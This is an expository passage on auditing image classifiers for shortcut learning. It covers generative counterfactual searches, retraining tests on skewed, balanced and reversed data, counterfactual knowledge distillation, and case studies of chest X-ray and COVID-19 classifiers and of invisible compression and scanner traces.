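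Goldwasser and Hooker use the same idea to score each labelled attribute by how much an attribute classifier's output differs between the counterfactual and the original. Their search drops the distance term and follows the gradient from the photograph's own code until the audited classifier's output reaches the target. They audited small convolutional networks trained on CelebA and do not mention pre-training. Across 100 counterfactuals for "young", heavy make-up and lipstick changed most. This fits Penzel and Denzler's suspicion that make-up had outweighed grey hair in one of their test faces.

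Such a list can include only attributes that somebody has labelled. CelebA has no label for hair length, so when Goldwasser and Hooker tested a gender classifier, changes in hair length showed up as changes in "wavy hair".

### Telling a core feature from a shortcut

Every classifier changes its prediction if the image changes enough, so a flip alone does not indicate a shortcut. The auditor has to decide whether the correct label has changed too. Delzer and Bender distinguish true counterfactual explanations, in which the core feature changes, from false ones. For a smile classifier, a true one alters the mouth. If a change to an unrelated feature flips the prediction, the network may have learned a shortcut.

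Suppose that the search starts from a light dog and ends when the classifier answers "cat". The auditor can interpret the result as follows:

| What the new picture shows | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A light cat | The classifier responds to shape, the core feature |
| A dark dog | Fur colour alone can flip the answer |
| A dark cat | Either feature could be responsible |
| The same light dog, with no visible difference | The search has found an adversarial example |

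The last outcome can occur even with a generator. Weng and colleagues attribute most of their failed searches to generated images that fooled the guiding classifier. Once its prediction had flipped, the classifier no longer pushed the image towards a visible change.

If the search turns a light dog into a dark cat, the auditor needs a further test that changes colour and shape separately, as in the previous section. Delzer and Bender recommend that each counterfactual should ideally change only one concept, which would avoid this outcome. But a search that always changes one concept from a light dog will miss a mixed rule that labels dark cats "cat" and everything else "dog", because the prediction flips only when both colour and shape change.

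### Correlations in the generator

The main objection to these methods, which also applies to the editing models in the previous section, is that the generator may have learned the correlation under test. In the two-pixel example, suppose the generator was trained only on majority images. It can then produce only (1, 2) and (−1, −2), a cat and a dog with matching corners. The search returns (−1, −2), so the corner changes even if the classifier ignores it. Likewise, a generator trained on few images of blond men may produce a woman when flipping the prediction requires blond hair.

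Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, found that editing one attribute of a face with a generator trained on CelebA could change others too. They looked for the direction in the latent code that adds make-up. Although they balanced the examples for gender, moving in this direction sometimes also removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. The edit flipped a smile classifier's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" for 12.4% of faces, but the make-up may not have been the only cause. The classifier was a convolutional network trained on CelebA, and they do not mention pre-training.

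Changing one attribute of an image can legitimately change others. Making a person older, for example, should also make grey hair more likely. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, object that searches for the smallest change that flips a prediction ignore these consequences, which a causal counterfactual includes. Their own method follows a diagram of which attributes cause which, which someone has to supply. The smallest change still has an advantage for finding shortcuts, because it can separate features that normally occur together, provided that the generator can produce the unusual combination.

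Masks limit the side effects. When Zeng and colleagues searched for images that flipped a smile classifier, 2.95 other facial attributes changed on average without a mask, 1.75 with a mask like MaskDiME's and 1.44 with their own. Stopping early and adjusting the strength of the search reduced the last figure to 1.22. A lower figure is not always better for an audit, though. If a classifier relied on make-up to detect smiles, an accurate counterfactual might change the make-up, which would raise the figure.

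A mask helps most when the shortcut occupies its own part of the picture, as a pacemaker does, and Weng and colleagues designed theirs for such cases. A mask cannot keep a cat's shape fixed while its fur changes colour, because both occupy the same pixels. A mask that covers 10% of the picture may also be too small for a shortcut that extends over the whole background. For the X-rays, Weng and colleagues also trained the classifier that guides the search only on patients with the disease, so that it could not use signs of disease to predict a pacemaker.

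Another weakness is that a search returns only one way of flipping the prediction, usually an easy one. If a classifier relies on both fur colour and collars, the search might darken the fur every time and never change a collar. Producing several counterfactuals for each photograph addresses this. Goldwasser and Hooker note that several different changes can each be a valid explanation of the same prediction.

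Repeating the search with new random noise may not produce that variety. Guo and colleagues ran their search five times per portrait and found an average visual difference of 0.04 between the results, compared with 0.21 for DiME. They argue that much of DiME's variety consists of irrelevant changes to the background. StylEx finds alternatives more directly, because it tests each style coordinate separately.

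People can catch some of the remaining errors. Denton and colleagues checked whether the mouth stayed the same in their images, and it did for make-up and blond hair. The direction for high cheekbones changed the whole expression, so they concluded that flips along it could not be used to assess bias. They also recommend having human raters look for correlations in the generator. Reviewers can tell whether a face is still smiling or a beard has disappeared, but if both have changed, they cannot see which change affected the prediction. Running the same search on a classifier trained without the skew, as a stricter version of the xGEMs test would do, helps to separate the generator's effects from the classifier's.

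## Confirming a suspected shortcut by retraining and by combining tests

An edit or a counterfactual search can show that a trained network relies on fur colour, but not why. The obvious explanation is that fur colour correlates with the class label in the training photographs. To test this, an auditor can train new networks on photographs in which the correlation is weaker, absent or reversed, and check whether their reliance on fur colour changes accordingly.

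### How to run a retraining test

1. Choose a signed measure of reliance, such as the causal concept effect of dark fur on the output for "cat". The sign shows which class the network associates with dark fur.

2. Build three training sets from the same collection. In the cat-and-dog task, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs could be dark in the skewed set, half of each in the balanced set, and 5% of the cats and 95% of the dogs in the reversed set.

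3. Train several networks on each set, starting every one from new random weights. A network that continues from the suspect's weights may keep part of what it learned from the skewed data.

4. Test all the networks on the same photographs with the same edits.

5. Compare the differences between training sets with the differences between runs on the same set.

Suppose that darkening the fur raises the output for "cat" by 42, 55, 38, 61 and 49 percentage points in five networks trained on the skewed set, and by 4, 7, 3, 9 and 2 points in five trained on the balanced set. The averages are 49 and 5, so the skew accounts for 44 points, give or take about 11 for the variation between runs. With only one network per set, the auditor could not tell how much of the difference came from the random starting weights.

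The training sets should differ only in the correlation. Balancing the 10,000 photographs from the earlier example by discarding images would leave 250 in each group, or 1,000 in all. A network trained on so few images may recognise shape poorly, so the auditor should cut the skewed set to 1,000 too. The share of cats, the architecture, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the stopping rule should also stay the same.

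| Reliance in the new networks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Strong after skewed training, near zero after balanced training, opposite sign after reversed training | The correlation caused the reliance |
| Weaker after balanced training, but not zero | The correlation caused part of it, and another correlated feature or a side effect of the edit may explain the rest |
| The same after all three | The correlation did not cause it, and the edit may be altering the core feature |
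| Very different between runs on the same set | The auditor needs more runs |
| Near zero after all three | The suspect network was unusual, or its training differed in some other way |

Reversal is the most informative of the three conditions. A damaged image or a poorly trained network could change the size of the measured effect, but is unlikely to make dark fur count towards "dog" in one set of networks and "cat" in another. Penzel and Denzler found this change of direction in their fur-colour networks, which probably started from random weights, though with only one network per training set.

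Even a clear result may not identify the exact feature. Balancing gender in the blond-hair task would also make hair length more balanced, so either could be the cause. To tell which, the auditor would have to balance one while leaving the other skewed. Small groups can also contain accidental correlations. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate that a property present in half of all images takes the same value in all n images of a small class with probability 2^(1−n). For ten images that is 1 in 512, so about two of every 1,000 such independent properties would be constant across the class by chance. Drawing a new sample of images for each run helps expose these chance correlations.

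### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran a retraining test with chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. All their pneumonia classifiers were DenseNet-121s that started from ImageNet weights, so the results show how the test works but are not evidence about training from scratch.

The suspected shortcut was the hospital where each X-ray was taken. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images, because knowing the hospital doesn't help to separate patients with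 pneumonia from those without it when all the images come from one hospital.

Zech and colleagues then built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. All five had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women, and differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The internal test images evidently had the same division as the training images. The external test used X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. The fourth column below, calculated from the case rates, shows what a classifier would score if it used only which hospital an X-ray came from.

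| Training set | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link to Mount Sinai | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Weaker link to Mount Sinai | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Weaker link to NIH | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Strong link to NIH | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

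Internal scores rose whichever hospital had more of the pneumonia cases. If pneumonia had merely been easier to see at Mount Sinai, moving cases to the NIH would have lowered the score. This is therefore good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

The Indiana results also fell as the link grew stronger, but they are weaker evidence because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% interval runs from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the one with the strongest link to Mount Sinai. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, since Zech and colleagues give only one result per training set.

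### Correcting a network with counterfactual images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation changes the training data without requiring anyone to name the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, start with a trained classifier and repeat four steps:

1. For each training image, search for a similar image that the classifier assigns to the other class.
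2. Ask a "teacher" whether the core feature has really changed. The teacher can be a person or another model.
3. If it has not, add the new image to the training data with the original label. A light dog that the search has darkened until the classifier answers "cat" goes in as a dog.
4. Train the classifier further on the enlarged dataset, and measure how many of its new counterfactuals the teacher accepts.

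They tested the method on the five tasks that Delzer and Bender later used to compare corrections. For the first four tasks, they used 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between shortcut and label. In most experiments the teacher was a network trained on a larger dataset without the skew. The table gives average group accuracy.

| Task | Before | After | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
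| Squares, with background brightness as the shortcut | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiles, with a watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair, with gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Tumours, with hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Ovarian follicles, with size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

The tumour classifier was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and the description of the experiments implies that the other four classifiers also started from random weights. The competing methods had perfect group labels, which this method did not need, but its teacher model was trained on unskewed data, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour either side.

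On the tumour task, Bender and colleagues also tried UNI, a large model pre-trained on tissue images. The gains were much smaller. Average group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.6% when they fine-tuned UNI, and from 70.6% to 75.2% when they trained only a final layer on its fixed features. The network trained from scratch started 13 to 15 points lower but reached a higher final accuracy than both.

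The network's accuracy on the minority groups must have improved. Before the correction, its average accuracy over all four groups was 55.3%, so its average on the two minority groups was at most 55.3%, assuming it did no worse on the majority groups. After the correction, its average on the minority groups was at least 57.4%, even if its accuracy on the majority groups was perfect. These figures do not show the accuracy of the worst group.

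This recovery does not prove that the hospital skew caused the original errors. The method also improved networks on data with no planted correlation, which Bender and colleagues attribute to other, unknown shortcuts. Another possible reason is that the teacher's labels helped the network learn the core feature from a small dataset. Hackstein and Bender report a similar gain with a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights. With the hospital correlation removed from the tumour data and 100 images in the smaller class, the method still raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 87.8% to 92.0%.

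Two controls help narrow down the explanation. When the teacher answered at random, accuracy on the squares fell to chance, so the extra images needed correct labels to help. Adding diffusion-model images that didn't target the classifier's weaknesses left the tumour result at 55.3%, though it raised the smile result to 63.1%. The counterfactuals give better evidence about the shortcut itself. In the published examples, the search changed the background, watermark or follicle size before the correction, and the square, mouth or cells afterwards.

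A shortcut may still be present even if retraining does not restore accuracy. When Bender and colleagues replaced their search method with an older one called ACE, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1%, although the shortcut was certainly there.

The method also fine-tunes the suspect network instead of training a new one, so it tests whether the reliance can be corrected but not what caused it. To test the cause, an auditor would train three groups of networks from random weights: one on the original images, one on the enlarged set, and one on the same number of generated images that preserve the skew.

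### An audit of COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks and tested them in several ways to find out what they had learned. The figures here come from the 2020 preprint, and the final version appeared in a journal in 2021.

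The main network was a DenseNet-121 that started from ImageNet weights and was trained separately on two datasets. In the first, the positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and nearly all the negatives came from one American hospital. In the second, positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region of Spain, but from different collections. Any consistent difference between the sources could therefore serve as a shortcut.

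**External test data.** The networks trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Those trained on the Spanish data scored 0.995 on their own test images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Both groups lost about half or more of their advantage over chance when tested on the other dataset.

A drop like this can have other causes. DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the meaning of the label had changed, since images in published papers may show clearer signs of disease than images from patients with a positive laboratory test. When they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, a large gap remained, with scores of 0.973 and 0.74. An AlexNet trained from random weights, the only such network in the audit, did not generalise better, so the ImageNet weights are unlikely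 to explain the whole drop.

**Attribution maps.** The researchers used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images, here X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers could use the maps to list possible shortcuts, which they could not do with the external test.

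**Generated counterfactuals.** A CycleGAN, a pair of generative networks, learned to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. One network changes the image, the other changes it back, and a penalty keeps the restored image close to the original. The CycleGAN learns from the two sets of images without using the classifier, so its changes show how the sets differ, not what the classifier uses. It altered the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also altered the side markers and the brightness of the borders.

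The researchers then ran the classifiers on the altered images. Their AUROC against the original labels fell from 0.991 to 0.14 on the first dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 on the second. The classifiers thus responded to something the CycleGAN had changed, but it had changed both the lungs and the markers.

**Manual edits.** To separate these, the researchers swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. They measured the output in log odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. For the negative image, the output rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the positive image, it fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%. Both changes were much larger than most of those produced by 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Copying the shoulders of a negative image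 to its top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in positive images, raised the output by about 6.5.

| Feature | Attribution maps | CycleGAN | Manual edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side markers | highlighted | changed | large effect |
| Shoulders and image borders | highlighted | borders changed | large effect for shoulders |
| Arrows and other annotations | highlighted | changed | no test |
| Diaphragm and heart outline | highlighted | no clear finding | no test |
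| Lungs | sometimes highlighted | changed | no test |

The agreement between the first two columns is weaker evidence than it appears, because Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments showed that maps can highlight a conspicuous mark whether or not it predicted the label, and a CycleGAN will change any mark that differs between the sources. The edits provide the strongest evidence for the markers and the shoulders, but each published result covers only one or two images, so these results do not show how often a marker would change a diagnosis.

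The audit did not include retraining on data with the correlation removed. Discarding images could not have balanced the data, because the two hospital collections that supplied the negatives contained no positives. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports the researchers' advice that every institution should contribute both positive and negative images. It also reports that they trained and audited hundreds of models, because the same published instructions can produce different networks by chance.

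### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

External testing only detects shortcuts that stop working at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the training and external sites, part of the external score of 0.76 may come from a shortcut.

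Chest drains are a clearer example. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so they correlate with the diagnosis almost everywhere. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a DenseNet-121 had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. It is unclear what weights the network started from. An external test with the usual share of drains could miss the problem, but comparing results on images with and without drains reveals it. The patients without drains matter most, because they may not have been treated yet.

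Newer audits generate the missing comparisons. *RoentMod* (2025) adds a disease finding to a real chest X-ray, and its results indicate that networks trained on several diagnoses at once may use one finding as a shortcut for another. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) changes attributes such as the direction of the X-ray beam, and reports that the resulting images can be used to detect and reduce a shortcut in a medical classifier. The starting weights of the classifiers in these two audits are also unclear.

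The second generator shows why such edits need checking. After it changed the beam direction, a separate network recognised the new direction in 99.6% of images, but correctly identified whether the patient had fluid around the lungs in only 72.6%. Either the edit had altered signs of the disease or the checking network was not very accurate.

### Cues that people cannot see

A side marker is easy to spot once a heatmap highlights it, but cameras, scanners and compression software can also leave faint patterns across the whole image. Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

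In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test whether such traces become shortcuts. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, which reduces file size by discarding fine detail. In each version of the dataset, they saved a chosen share of images with their class's setting and the rest with random settings. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version, probably from random weights, since the training task was ImageNet itself.

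As the correlation between class and compression grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same correlation and fell on the original test images. The pneumonia experiment showed the same pattern, but here the cue was one that a person would hardly notice. Two vision transformers gave similar results.

To measure reliance more directly, Stojnić and colleagues labelled each test image using the training images that the network represented as most similar to it. In one condition, only training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image. In the other, all training images except those of the correct class had the same compression as the test image. A network that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both conditions. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, and by more for networks trained with stronger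 correlations.

They found a similar effect for camera traces in ResNet-50s that they trained from scratch. These networks learned to match 6.4 million web images with their captions, so they were general image encoders, not classifiers with a fixed list of labels. They varied how closely the subject of a picture correlated with the camera's manufacturer and settings. When the correlation was stronger, the camera traces interfered more with recognising the subject. A probe's accuracy at reading the camera details from the network did not follow the correlation as clearly, so here too, how well a network encoded a feature was a poor guide to how much it relied on that feature.

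For an invisible cue, the useful tests are those that don't depend on a person noticing it:

- **Exact edits.** An auditor can save the same picture with different compression settings and compare the outputs. Camera traces are harder to change, but two cameras can photograph the same scene.
- **Group errors.** If the files record the camera or scanner, the auditor can compare accuracy for each combination of label and device.
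- **Retraining.** The auditor can balance the devices across the labels, or save all images with the same settings, and train again from new random weights.
- **Held-out devices.** The auditor can train without one scanner and test on it, which works only if that scanner's traces differ from those of the others.

Attribution maps are of little use here because the trace, like fur colour, shares its pixels with the object. Clustering maps or image patches has the same weakness if a person has to work out what each cluster shares. A counterfactual search may return an image with no visible change, which the auditor would probably dismiss as an adversarial example. Generated images can also carry their own traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression settings, and the networks still became sensitive to compression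 and resizing.

Another way to look for a cue is to train a network to detect it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this for differences in sharpness and contrast, then checked whether the detectors could separate COVID-19-positive from negative X-rays. They could in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This shows that the cue correlates with the label in COVIDx, but an edit or a retraining test is still needed to show that a classifier uses it. The detectors were mainly DenseNets, and their starting weights are unclear.

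Retraining can also fail to identify which trace matters. In Stojnić and colleagues' experiment, correlating only compression with the class made the networks encode resizing and camera manufacturer more strongly too. Adding blur, greyscale and random colour changes during ordinary ImageNet training reduced the effect of compression from 2.7 to 1.4 points, of resizing from 4.2 to 1.8 and of camera type from 3.5 to 1.6. If reliance falls after such a change, the auditor knows that low-level traces were involved, but not which one.

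A drop in performance on a held-out scanner needs equally careful interpretation. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, studied 460 liver scans from three MRI scanners. One of their models was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which used measurements of the image and had no pre-trained weights. When the training data included all three scanners, its AUROC for severe scarring on one scanner was 0.726. When they left that scanner out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.171, which means the model usually ranked patients without severe scarring above patients with it.

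The cause was a processing error that had left the liver image empty in 115 of the 460 examinations. The error affected the scanners differently, and mixing their images in training had hidden it. Pritha and colleagues also found that every set of image features they tested encoded which scanner was used, including those of a ConvNeXt network that started from ImageNet weights. How strongly the features encoded the scanner did not predict how well a model worked on a new one.
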